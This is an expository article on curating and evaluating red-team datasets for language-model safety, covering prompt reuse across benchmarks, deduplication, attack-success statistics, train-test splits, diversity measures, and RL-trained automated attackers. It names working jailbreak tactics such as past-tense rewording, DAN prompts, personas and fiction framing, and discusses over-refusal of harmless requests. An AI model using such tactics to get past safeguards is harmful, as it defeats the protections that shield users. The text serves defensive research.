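New datasets often reuse prompts from old ones. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 open datasets for language model safety. Of the 59 that appeared in 2024, 34 took some or all of their prompts from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. Another 26 of the 144 used templates, filling the blanks in a fixed sentence with different words. AdvBench and HarmBench are popular starting points. StrongREJECT, a later set of 313 prompts, takes 25 directly from AdvBench. Golchin and Wetter found that papers had cited AdvBench,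 HarmBench and their main descendants more than 5,700 times.

While looking for people to interview, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for red-teaming datasets. They stopped after 100 results because many of the later ones were copies of datasets higher up the list. Of the 22 practitioners they interviewed, ten reused existing datasets. One had noticed that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially. Another said that BeaverTails, a large set of questions and answers about harmful topics, lists over 100 harmful actions but that most are rewordings of one another.

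People who reuse a dataset usually adopt its definition of harm too. Practitioners who sampled from AdvBench or BeaverTails kept their categories, and one who filtered data with a toxicity classifier adopted that classifier's definition of toxicity. Diversity came to mean having examples in every category on the chosen list. One participant considered a dataset representative for that reason, although checking coverage this way can't reveal harms missing from the list. One exception was a participant who removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels. Fifteen of the 22 participants were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are better evidence about academic datasets than about the private files of company red teams.

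The inherited categories make datasets hard to merge. AdvBench has no categories, HarmBench has seven, and JailbreakBench, a later set of 100 harmful requests, has ten that don't line up with HarmBench's. To build UnifiedBench, de Sá and colleagues defined categories by how a response does harm rather than the setting in which the harm occurs. They therefore dropped "economic harm" as a category and moved its prompts to others, such as disinformation or illegal activity. Two annotators sorted all of AdvBench by hand and used "illegal" only when nothing more specific fitted. They also added a category for breaking an operator's rules, for instance when a customer-service chatbot gives political opinions.

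That new category had the highest ASR in their tests, at 40% for both small models. But it contains only ten prompts, all of which the researchers wrote. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

Relabeling also did not reduce repetition. UnifiedBench keeps all 520 AdvBench prompts, which make up 64% of its 810 entries. It leaves out 20 JailbreakBench prompts that were already in the other two lists, although 45 of JailbreakBench's 100 prompts come from earlier collections, according to its source notes.

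Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, kept each source's categories separate instead of merging them. One of their datasets combines four moderation datasets whose category lists have 13, 14 and 19 entries. Each example pairs a text with one rule from that text's own source and a label for whether the text breaks it. A text is therefore never marked as free of profanity just because its source has no "profanity" category. For two of the four sources, they also discarded any label that only a minority of annotators had chosen. A curator can preserve the source categories by storing the original label next to any new one.

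These category lists all sort prompts by what the attacker wants, not by the tactic used, so a merged dataset can cover every category even if all its prompts ask in the same way.

### What duplicates do to an attack success rate

Suppose a model fails on 10% of a test's prompts. How far might that figure be from the true rate? The usual measure is the standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from having tested these prompts and not others like them. For *n* independent prompts and an ASR of *p*, it is

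*standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )*

With 520 independent prompts and an attack success rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. If the 520 are really 104 groups of five equivalent prompts, and the model either fails on all five or refuses all five in each group, the test has only 104 independent results and the standard error is 2.9 points. The 95% range widens from roughly 7–13% to 4–16%. A score of 14% for a new version of the model would then no longer suggest that it got worse, as it would if all 520 prompts were independent.

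Real groups will fall somewhere in between. Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision:

*effective sample size = n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )*

Here *m* is the number of prompts per group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. The 520 prompts count as 520 when *ρ* is 0, as 173 when it is 0.5, and as 104 when it is 1. A count of 173 gives a standard error of 2.3 points. An evaluator can estimate the uncertainty without knowing *ρ* by drawing whole groups at random from the results, recalculating the ASR, and repeating this a thousand times to see how much the ASR varies.

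Small prompt sets make safety test results imprecise, even without duplicates. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report that common sets of jailbreak prompts have only 100 to 500 entries, and that some studies use as few as 40 of them. They calculate that 75 successes in 150 attempts give a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. That calculation treats the prompts as independent, so duplicates would widen the interval. Golchin and Wetter also note that several prompts in a small subset may come from one group.

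Duplicates can also shift the ASR. If a model answers 20 of 100 different requests, its ASR is 20%. Adding 100 copies of one request that it refuses lowers the ASR to 10% with no change in the model. Golchin and Wetter worry about errors in this direction, where a model looks safer than it is. Copies of a request that gets through would raise the ASR instead. Duplicates also affect training. The loss is usually an average over examples, so a request that appears 50 times has 50 times the influence of one that appears once.

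### From exact copies to shared tactics

Curators usually begin with the cheapest method and move to more expensive ones for whatever is left.

Exact hashing finds identical texts by converting each text into a short code that is always the same for identical texts. The curator first removes differences like capitalization and extra spaces, then looks for codes that occur more than once. The record should still keep the original text, because odd capitalization or spacing may be what made the attack work.

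Some teams hash only the beginning of each text. Wu and Wei compared the first 120 characters of jailbreak templates, the reusable text that attackers wrap around a request, and ended up with 257 templates. This method is fast, but it misses copies with a new first line and treats different templates with the same opening as duplicates. The creators of RealNews, a collection of news articles, had removed articles with the same first 100 characters, but *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) still identified 13.63% of the remaining examples as near-duplicates.

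MinHash finds texts that share many word sequences. It starts by listing every sequence of, say, five consecutive words in each text. The similarity of two texts is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. Calculating this similarity for every pair takes too long in a large collection. For example, the 38,961 attacks that Anthropic released would need about 759 million comparisons.

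MinHash avoids most of them. It applies a hash function to every sequence in a text and keeps only the smallest resulting number. For two texts, the chance that these smallest numbers agree equals *s*. Repeating this with 100 different hash functions gives each text a signature of 100 numbers, which the program cuts into *b* = 20 bands of *r* = 5 numbers each. Two texts become a candidate pair if all five numbers agree in at least one band. All five agree in a given band with probability *s^r*, so the chance of a match somewhere is

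*P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b*

| Similarity *s* | Chance of becoming a candidate pair |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 19% |
| 0.6 | about 80% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% |

The method almost never misses a pair with a similarity of 0.8, but it also proposes about one in five pairs at 0.4, so a second, more exact comparison has to confirm each candidate. Lee and colleagues used much longer signatures, with 450 bands of 20 numbers. This keeps the chance of proposing a pair above 99% at 0.8 and reduces it to almost nothing at 0.4, but it requires 9,000 numbers per text. They then accepted a pair only if the two texts were also more than 80% alike when compared token by token.

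Embedding similarity can find paraphrases that share few words, but the meaning of a score such as 0.9 depends on the embedding model and on how alike the texts are to begin with. A curator can set the threshold by reading a sample of pairs at several similarity scores and noting where they stop being the same attack. Golchin and Wetter limited each input to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is ample for AdvBench but could cut off the payload of a long jailbreak and leave only the wrapper to compare.

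The last step is for a person or a language model to read the findings and group them by payload and tactic. This is the slowest method and the only one that compares findings by what a defense should learn from them. RETA, the defense against prompt injection, also compares attacks by strategy.

### Where text similarity goes wrong

Attackers often reuse a long wrapper with a new payload. If ten words of a 200-word text state the request, replacing them changes 14 of the text's 196 five-word sequences, so the two versions have a similarity of 0.87. MinHash will almost certainly flag them as duplicates, even if one request is for a poem full of slurs and the other is for a weapon. If the curator keeps only one version, the dataset will show the wrapper working with only one payload.

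Short prompts cause the opposite error. A 12-word request has only eight five-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle breaks five of them. The similarity falls to 0.23, and MinHash misses the pair almost 99% of the time. Using two-word sequences instead raises the similarity to 0.69 and the chance of a match to about 97%. A setting that suits web pages can therefore fail on a list of short prompts like AdvBench. Any method that counts shared words will miss a tactic rewritten entirely in new words.

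The fake supplier's email from the payee case shows how the two errors look in practice. The variants below are invented.

| Second email, compared with the first | Payload | Tactic | Text similarity | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the supplier's name is different | Same | Same | High | Keep one, with a count |
| Same wording, but it asks for the payroll file | Different | Same | High | Keep both |
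| Same false authority and same request, in new words | Same | Same | Low | Keep both, and let them share one weight |
| Same request, but it appeals to an emergency instead | Same | Different | High or low | Keep both |

Deduplication can also wrongly remove harmless examples. For another dataset, Wu and Wei took requests from 31 public red-team sources and had the AI model Claude write pairs, each with a harmful request and a harmless one that share as many words as possible. In one pair, for example, the harmful request is about printing banknotes at home and the harmless one is about printing stage money. In 15% of the pairs, the two requests differ by at most three words. A program that compares only text would merge many of these pairs and remove the contrast that teaches a classifier to avoid over-refusal. Deduplication should therefore never merge examples with different labels.

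Their work also shows that a dataset can be repetitive without containing duplicates. They banned obvious words like "steal" and "scam" from the harmful side and tracked other words that often appeared on only one side. When the writing was finished, pairs with "never" only on the harmful side still outnumbered pairs with it only on the harmless side by 13,896. Rewriting some of the pairs cut this difference to 7,377. A classifier can still use the word as a shortcut, and removing duplicates would not have helped because the pairs were all different.

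### When to delete, count or down-weight

Two findings are near-duplicates if they differ only in ways that don't matter to the defense, so which ones to remove depends on the defense. Every rewording matters if the defense is a filter that blocks exact strings, but none of the four emails in the table adds much if it is a rule that no email may authorize a payment.

Changes in tense show how hard it is to judge duplicates by eye. A harmful request and its past-tense version have the same payload and most of the same words, and an embedding model would probably rate them as very similar. Yet Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that putting requests in the past tense got many of them past models that refused the direct version. A curator who had merged the two versions and kept the present-tense one would have discarded the finding. Before merging two versions, it is sensible to run each several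 times against the current system. If one gets through much more often, both should stay.

Curators can safely delete copies that add no information, such as those created when two people import the same log. But identical inputs with separate outputs are repeated trials of one attack, and together they show how often it works. The curator should store them as one finding, with the number of attempts and successes for each version of the system.

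When near-duplicates arrive independently, the team can keep one example and record how many there were. If 40 customers report almost the same email, one or two copies are enough to train the defense, but the team needs the total to decide what to fix first. The total should count separate attackers or incidents. In Anthropic's early collection, some workers reused templates to earn more, so a raw count would partly reflect how the company paid people.

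Down-weighting keeps all the wordings but limits their influence. If a group has *m* members, each gets a weight of 1/*m* in the training loss, so a group of 50 counts as much as a single finding. Drawing one member at random from each group in every pass through the data has much the same effect, and still trains the defense on most of the wordings over time. Down-weighting is the better choice for paraphrases, because variety in wording may help even when the tactic stays the same. But weighting all groups equally can overcorrect, because a one-off attack then counts as much as one that hundreds of people use, and so does any mistake in its label. Weighting each member by 1/√*m* is a compromise that gives a group of 50 about seven times the influence of a single finding.

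Teams need to record how they removed duplicates, since a later team may want to reverse the decision. Wu and Wei report that the collection scripts for 17 of their 31 sources no longer exist, so for those sources they could list only what the saved files contained. Their first pool of requests kept 504 of AdvBench's 520 prompts after filtering and deduplication, whereas Golchin and Wetter kept 207. Both counts are valid, but readers could not explain the difference without knowing the method and threshold behind each.

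### What general training data can and can't tell us

The strongest evidence for removing duplicates comes from the web text used to pretrain language models. In 2021, Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 61,000 times in C4, a large collection of web pages. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 with and without its duplicates, then had them generate text without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the output belonged to passages copied word for word from that data, compared with 0.2% after one pass through the data without near-duplicates. The models trained without duplicates saw less text but predicted new text about as well or slightly better.

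Deduplication may not bring the same benefit to a defense. Much of the repetition in C4 came from computer-generated pages that differed only in a place name or a date, so removing them lost little of value. Repetition in a red-team dataset may reflect what attackers really do. Copying is also a failure when a model writes text, whereas a defense is supposed to remember known attacks and fails only if it has learned nothing else. Lee and colleagues also state that they did not investigate what harm deduplication might do.

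Later work examines duplicates that share a meaning but not the same wording. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports many reworded benchmark questions in the training data of *Olmo 3*, an open language model whose developers had tried hard to filter duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on such questions raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning test, by up to 22 percentage points, while scores on a comparison test stayed flat, so the models had not improved at reasoning in general. Gains on a programming test, however, did extend to a second programming test.

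For a red team, this means a defense can do well on paraphrases of its training attacks without improving against other attacks, which is the pattern the transfer gap is meant to expose. The paper also recommends using a small model trained to judge whether two items mean the same thing, rather than relying on embedding thresholds. A version for attacks would need examples labeled by payload and tactic, since a general model would probably make the same mistakes with wrappers.

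No published study appears to have trained the same defense on a red-team dataset with and without its near-duplicates and compared the results on unseen tactics. It would not be difficult to train one version on every finding, one on a single example from each group of near-duplicates, and one on weighted groups, all for the same number of steps, and then test all three on the same new attacks and harmless requests. For now, the case for deduplicating training data rests on analogy and on the extra weight that duplicates give an attack in training, and it is much weaker than the case for keeping duplicates out of the test set.

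### Keep each group on one side of the split

Engineers normally test a defense on a random part of the data that they kept out of training. Duplicates make this test unreliable, because the defense can pass by recognizing near-copies of attacks it was trained on. If attacks come in groups of five near-copies and a random 20% go into the test set, 99.8% of the test attacks will have at least one near-copy in the training data.

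The remedy is to assign each group of related examples entirely to the training set or the test set. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) grouped examples by question for classifiers that judge whether a model's response is harmful. They had put about 10,000 prompts to 16 models under several attack techniques, which gave 563,216 pairs of prompts and responses. Because the same question could appear with many models and techniques, a random split would have let the classifier learn which questions tend to produce harmful answers.

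Duplicates that appear in both training and test data can inflate measured accuracy. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) measured this effect in an unrelated task, sorting purchases into categories. In all 24 comparisons of word-based classifiers, random splits overstated accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points relative to splits that kept identical items together. The full effect may be larger, because the grouped splits still allowed near-duplicates on both sides. In red-team data, the effect could be bigger or smaller, depending on how often attacks repeat.

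How a team should group its findings depends on what it claims about its defense. A team that wants to show that its defense handles new payloads should keep all findings with the same payload on the same side of the split between training and test data, and one that claims to handle new tactics should do the same for tactics. *DriftNet* (2026), a detector of prompt injection in AI agents, uses a split in which no task template appears in both training and test data, because the detector could otherwise score well by recognizing the task. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests whether AI tutors give in to students' mistakes, keeps all variants of a trick question together for the same reason.

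The groups kept together in a train-test split can also be too small. Wu and Wei always keep a harmful request and its harmless counterpart on the same side of the split, but they wrote about 520,000 pairs from some 184,000 requests. This rule alone doesn't stop two pairs from the same request from landing on opposite sides. They also group the jailbreak version of their data by pair rather than by wrapper, so they test new requests inside wrappers that the classifier may have seen in training.

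A separate test dataset can also overlap with the training data. Jeon and colleagues tested their classifiers on JailbreakBench and another benchmark, neither of which they had used in training, but they had trained on HarmBench and part of AdvBench. De Sá and colleagues found that 20 of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests were already in those two datasets, so some of the test requests had probably appeared in the training data. Engineers should search for duplicates across all their datasets before splitting any of them. When Lee and colleagues found a text in both the training and test sets, they removed it only from the training set, which kept the test unchanged and comparable with earlier results.

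A team should group its findings, split the groups, and only then generate variants from the training side. If it generates variants first and then splits at random, each original and its variants will end up on both sides of the split.

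## How is the diversity of a set of attacks measured, and does more diversity help?

A collection of attacks can be free of duplicates and still be narrow, because a hundred different emails may all rely on the same false claim of authority. Curators measure diversity to detect this, but the common measures can give very different results for the same data.

Part of the disagreement arises because "diverse" has several meanings. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) divides diversity into variety (how many kinds of item a collection holds), balance (how evenly the items fall into those kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are). A red team must also decide what counts as a kind, since attacks vary in wording, payload and tactic.

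### Five measures

**Self-BLEU** measures repeated wording. It uses BLEU, a machine-translation score for how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. The curator scores each attack against all the others and averages the results. A result of 1 means every attack repeats another, and 0 means the attacks share no wording. Some papers report one minus this figure, so that higher means more diverse.

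**Mean pairwise distance** compares embeddings. The curator takes one minus the cosine similarity of every pair of attacks and averages the results.

**The Vendi score** estimates how many different items a collection effectively contains. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers count the effective number of species in a habitat. The curator chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for entirely different ones, and puts the similarity of every pair into a table *K* with *n* rows and *n* columns. The score is

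*Vendi score = exp( − Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ )*

where the *λᵢ* are the eigenvalues of *K/n*. Eigenvalues are numbers that summarize the structure of a table like this, and here they always add up to 1. If every item is either identical to another or entirely different from it, each nonzero eigenvalue is simply the share of the collection that one distinct item takes up.

**Entropy over tactic labels** is *H = − Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of findings labeled with tactic *i*. Its exponential, *exp(H)*, is the effective number of tactics.

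**Coverage** is the share of categories in a taxonomy that contain at least one finding. The taxonomy may be a list of tactics or a grid, such as one that crosses types of harm with tactics.

Suppose a file has 100 findings, of which 97 are identical and 3 are unlike everything else. The eigenvalues are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The sum in the formula is 0.030 for the large group plus 0.138 for the other three, or 0.168. The score is *exp(0.168)*, or about 1.18, so the file is only slightly more diverse than 100 copies of one attack. Deduplication leaves four findings with nothing in common, which score 4. The table gives all five measures for this file, assuming the four distinct findings use different tactics from a list of ten.

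| Measure | All 100 findings | The 4 left after deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0.97 | 0 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.06 | 1 |
| Vendi score | 1.18 | 4 |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.18 | 4 |
| Coverage of the ten tactics | 40% | 40% |

Both Vendi scores are useful. The first, 1.18, reflects what a defense would mostly be trained on if it used the raw file, and the second, 4, reflects how many distinct findings the file contains. The rise to 4 comes from giving the four findings equal weight. If the 97 copies were merged into one item that kept 97% of the weight, the score would stay at 1.18. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalizes the score by adding a setting, the order, that controls how much rare items count. For the raw file, order 0 gives 4, the standard order 1 gives 1.18, and order 2 gives 1.06. The low orders are also useful to a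 team that worries about rare attacks.

### What the measures miss

Self-BLEU measures only wording, so fifty rewordings of one tactic score as diverse, while fifty different payloads in the same long wrapper score as repetitive.

Mean pairwise distance becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. For two equally large groups of attacks with nothing in common, it is about 0.5. It rises to 0.75 for four groups and 0.875 for eight, while the Vendi score doubles each time, from 2 to 4 to 8. This weakness also appears in real text. Su and colleagues built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in variety, balance or disparity, then tested whether 21 embedding-based measures ranked them correctly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, Graph Entropy averaged 0.88 and the Vendi score 0.77. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, scored only about half as high as it had on simulated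 data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. However, its results improved with one of the other embedding models, and encyclopedia sentences are quite unlike attacks.

The Vendi score depends on how the curator measures similarity. Embeddings of real attacks rarely have a similarity near 0, because the attacks share a language and often a subject. Four findings with different tactics and a similarity of 0.8 between every pair would score only 1.8. Scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing collections of the same size with the same embedding model. The model must also capture the kind of difference the curator wants to measure. In the Wikipedia tests, an embedding of writing style could not detect diversity of meaning, and an embedding of meaning may be just as poor at detecting diversity of tactics.

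Labels describe tactics directly, but label entropy treats every pair of tactics as equally different, ignores variety within a tactic, and depends on accurate labeling. Coverage shares these limits and also ignores how evenly attacks are spread across categories, since one weak example is enough for a category to count as covered. As with lists of harms, neither measure can show which tactics are missing from the list.

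All five measures describe the attacks, but a team could also measure what the attacks make the model do. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* does this with semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's harmful outputs vary in meaning. If two attacks look different but produce the same failure, the second adds no diversity by this measure.

### Why automated attackers narrow

People who write attacks by hand get tired or reuse what works, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did with their templates. Automated attackers also reuse what works. Many are trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. If only success earns a reward, training keeps reinforcing the first tactic that works, as happened with He and colleagues' attack generator.

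In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study by Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), the trained attackers became very effective but relied on a narrow set of framings. The study's method, AdvGRPO, alternates between training an attacker and training a defender. The attacker writes several attacks for the same harmful request, a language model scores them, and training makes the attacks that scored above the group's average more likely. The defender then learns to resist these attacks while still answering harmless requests.

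The resulting defenders did well on some tests and poorly on others. The table compares them with a defender from AdvGame, an earlier method that also trains both attacker and defender. All started from the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts are jailbreaks that people wrote and shared online, and WildJailbreak combines tactics found in real users' conversations. The last column gives the share of XSTest's harmless but risky-sounding requests that each model answered.

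| Defender | HarmBench ASR | DAN ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 18.8% | 39.3% | 85.9% | 95.6% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 10.3% | 8.5% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, smaller attacker | 8.1% | 25.7% | 31.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, larger attacker | 4.7% | 24.0% | 21.2% | 93.6% |

With the larger attacker, AdvGRPO matches AdvGame on HarmBench, whose standard requests ask for harm directly, but does much worse on DAN and WildJailbreak. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow training attacks may be the reason, but did not test this. The methods also use different training algorithms, and the AdvGame figures come from that method's own paper. AdvGame's defender refused more of the harmless XSTest requests, so some of its advantage could come from general caution. But caution can't easily explain the whole gap, because the same defender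 answered more of the harmless WildJailbreak requests (94.4% against 88.8%). The DAN result is unlikely to be due to chance. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated their full method three times with a fixed training budget, the DAN rate averaged 22.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

The comparison also shows why the effect of diversity is hard to isolate. The larger attacker produced a safer defender on all of these attack tests, so the strength of the attacks matters as well as their range, and one training set may work better than another only because its attacks are stronger.

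### Reproducing and tracing the loss

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the narrowing with a different defender and a simpler reward that depended only on success. Before training and after every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. The study measured the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request and reported

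*diversity retention = average distance after training ÷ average distance before training*

After 24 attacker updates, retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs, so the attacks had lost nearly 40% of their spread. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. These successes were against the original defender, so the defender's later training did not affect them. In two of the runs, the attacks became more diverse during the first updates, with retention peaking at 1.41 and 1.66, before their diversity fell.

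Some of the measured loss came from length, because the attacks grew longer during training and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention was between 0.68 and 0.72, which is still a loss but a smaller one. This result is less certain because most of the later attacks fell into a single open-ended length group.

The mix of tactics also changed. The share of successful attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Applying the entropy formula to the published shares gives an effective number of tactics that fell from about 3.8 to 3.0. These figures pool runs that ended quite differently. In one run, four tactics each still accounted for at least 17% of successes. A program assigned the tactic labels by comparing embeddings, and nobody checked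 them by hand.

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava asked where in the training loop the narrowing begins. The defender might cause it by learning to block most tactics, which leaves the attacker with the few that still work. To test this, Tava ran the training with a defender that learned, with a defender that never changed, and with a learning defender but an attacker that learned at half speed.

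| Version | Retention after 12 updates | Retention after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Defender learns | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Defender never changes | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Defender learns, slower attacker | 0.995 | 0.705 |

The attacks became less diverse even when the defender was fixed, and did so sooner than when it was trained. Training the defender seems to have delayed the loss of diversity without preventing it. Extremely large updates and the selection of training examples explained little of this loss.

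The attacks most likely became less diverse because the attacker was rewarded for success. In all 72 updates from the three earlier runs, including the first, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. An attack that closely resembled a recent success was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. Rewarding success would therefore lead the attacker to write a narrower range of attacks. By the end of the run with a learning defender, more than 80% of its attacks opened with the same four words.

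This explanation fits the records, but the study didn't change the reward to see whether the narrowing stopped. Each version ran only once. The version with a learning defender and the version with a fixed one had identical settings for their first two updates, yet their retention already differed by 0.16. Neither study tested whether a defender trained on the narrower attacks was worse.

### When wording and strategy come apart

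In the follow-up, two measures of diversity gave different results. In the runs at normal speed, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request fell by about half, from 0.211 to 0.109 and 0.108, while a measure based on shared three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its starting value throughout. A team that checked only wording would have missed this loss of diversity. Two long texts can share an opening and a way of framing the request but have almost no other three-word sequences in common.

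A language model can phrase the same idea in countless ways, so randomness in its choice of words doesn't reliably lead to new strategies. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two techniques that keep a model's choice of the next token varied. One increased the diversity of attacks slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the word choice varied, but the attacker's dominant strategy stayed the same.

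Conversely, a small change in wording can amount to a new tactic, as with the requests in the past tense. Even labels and embeddings can give conflicting results. In one of Tava's runs, the mix of labeled tactics became more even while attacks within each tactic grew more alike. A single score would have hidden one of these changes, so a curator should report the diversity of wording, payload and tactic separately.

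### Rewarding variety

One remedy is quality-diversity search, which looks for the best example of each of many kinds instead of the best example overall. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applies it to attacks, using a grid with, for example, types of harm on one side and attack styles on the other. A language model rewrites an attack from the grid to fit a chosen square, and the new version replaces the one already there if a judge finds it more effective. A strong role-play attack therefore can't displace a weaker one that uses slang, because the two are in different squares. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) uses the same idea to train attackers, with harm categories from a widely used guard classifier and an expanded list of Rainbow Teaming's styles.

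The method can find only the kinds of attack that somebody put on the grid. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method also needs well-designed prompts for rewriting and judging, and a set of human-written attacks to start from.

Another remedy is to reward the attacker for novelty. In 2024, Beutel and colleagues gave the attacker varied goals and rewarded attacks that differed from its earlier attempts. Curiosity-driven red teaming rewarded each attack for its average distance from all past attacks. DiveR-CT found that once the history is long, another copy of an unusual attack barely changes this average, so the attacker can keep collecting the reward by repeating it. DiveR-CT instead measured the distance to the 16 most similar past attacks, so the reward for repeating an attack drops immediately.

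DiveR-CT also stopped rewarding the attacker for ever more harmful replies. It counted any reply above a chosen harm threshold as a success, which left the attacker free to look for variety. At an attack success rate (ASR) of about 87%, one minus Self-BLEU, a measure of diversity, was 0.75 for DiveR-CT, 0.57 for the curiosity method, and only 0.04 for an attacker rewarded mainly for harm. Diversity still traded off against ASR, rising on every reported measure as the researchers lowered DiveR-CT's ASR from 87% to 49%.

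Zhao and colleagues also tested DiveR-CT with the average over all past attacks put back in. The attacker then had the highest mean pairwise distance, 0.411 compared with 0.391, but did worse on Self-BLEU and on Vendi scores for wording and meaning. An attacker trained to maximize one measure of diversity may become less diverse on others, so a team should keep at least one measure out of the reward as a check.

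*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) changes the attacker's starting point instead of its reward. It gives the attacker a description of a person, such as an engineer or a pharmacist, and prompts it to write a harmful request from that person's point of view. Many other tools rewrite a fixed list of harmful requests, so their attacks stay close to that list. The mean pairwise distance between attacks was about 0.8 for AutoRed and between 0.29 and 0.67 for five other tools. RETA, the prompt injection defense from 2026, rewards its attack generator for new strategies. This approach comes closest to what Bullwinkel and colleagues now recommend for AdvGRPO.

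### Do diverse attacks train better defenses?

In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) report the most direct experiments on this question. They had a language model play many characters to generate requests, then disguised the requests with six existing jailbreak methods. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 3,000 requests, each paired with a safe reply, and varied one kind of diversity between sets while trying to hold the others constant.

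To test wording, they made one less varied training set by rewriting the requests in simpler vocabulary and another by choosing requests that resembled one another. Averaged over seven test sets, the attack success rate was 27% before training, 19% after training on either of the less varied sets, and 12% after training on the original requests. Choosing similar requests probably made the subjects less varied too, so the rewritten set is a fairer test of wording, although simplifying a request may also change how harmful or specific it is.

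For payloads, training on two types of harm worked slightly better on those two types than training on all fourteen, but worse on the other twelve. This is probably the cleanest of the three results, and it shows that diversity has a drawback when the number of examples is fixed, because each type gets fewer of them.

To test tactics, the researchers applied either one jailbreak method or a mixture of six to the same underlying requests. ReNeLLM, one of the single methods, combines paraphrasing, changes of structure and misspelling. The table gives the ASR on four of their seven test sets.

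| Attacks used in training | Past-tense requests | Requests adapted to a persona | DAN | JailbreakV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 44% | 49% | 45% |
| Past tense only | 12% | 49% | 30% | 28% |
| ReNeLLM only | 20% | 36% | 26% | 24% |
| Mixture of six methods | 3% | 9% | 20% | 19% |

The mixture did best on all four test sets, but its advantage in the first two columns overstates how well it generalizes. Those columns test past-tense rewriting and personas, which are both among the six methods in the mixture. DAN and JailbreakV come closer to testing unseen tactics, although DAN prompts often use personas too. On those two sets, the mixture beat ReNeLLM alone by only five or six percentage points.

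The training sets also differed in more than diversity. A disguised request entered the mixture only if it had got past Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that the researchers then trained, whereas the single-method sets apparently had no such filter. In the first column, training on the mixture protected better against past-tense requests than training on only past-tense requests. It is hard to attribute this to variety alone. The filter may help explain it, since the model may have learned more because every disguised example in the mixture exposed a real weakness.

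The table also gives only one result per defense, and *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the same recipe can produce models with different weak points. In that study, changing the safety data had a larger effect on which prompts worked than changing the training run did. Large differences between training sets are therefore plausible, but a five-point gap between single runs is weak evidence.

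In another fairly controlled comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained models on successful attacks from three attackers, with the same proportion of ordinary data and three runs for each. Attacks from their method, DiveR-CT, produced safer models than attacks from the curiosity method, though the two methods had about the same attack success rate. Attacks from the attacker rewarded mainly for harm produced the least safe models. But the defended model was a version of GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, and the three sets of attacks may have differed in subject and style as well as diversity.

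Other evidence is only correlational. When Diao and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 AutoRed attacks, the ASR fell from 44.6% to 19.4% for ReNeLLM's attacks but rose slightly, from 2.6% to 3.7%, for another unseen set of attacks, which hide requests in code. They did not compare this with training on a less diverse set of the same size, so the result shows that the attacks were useful but not that their diversity was the reason. The gap between AdvGRPO and AdvGame has the same weakness.

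A better Self-BLEU score doesn't reliably predict which existing dataset will produce the safer model. Wu and colleagues also trained models on four older datasets, using the same procedure to write the safe replies for all of them. WildChat had the least repetitive wording of the four, with a Self-BLEU of 0.04, and AART had the most, at 0.13. But on the five test sets that don't come from the training datasets, the average ASR was 16% after training on WildChat and 10% after training on AART. This doesn't show that repetition helps, because WildChat consists of real conversations and differs from AART in many other ways.

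More varied payloads and tactics should help, but their effect on unseen tactics is probably much smaller than the headline figures. Some defenses may need little variety, since AttentionSwitch worked almost as well without any jailbreaks in its training data as with them. A better experiment would train the same model on separate sets of attacks that use one, three or ten tactics, with equal numbers of equally effective attacks in each set. It would repeat each run several times and test on tactics that none of the sets contain.

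### Variety from useless attacks

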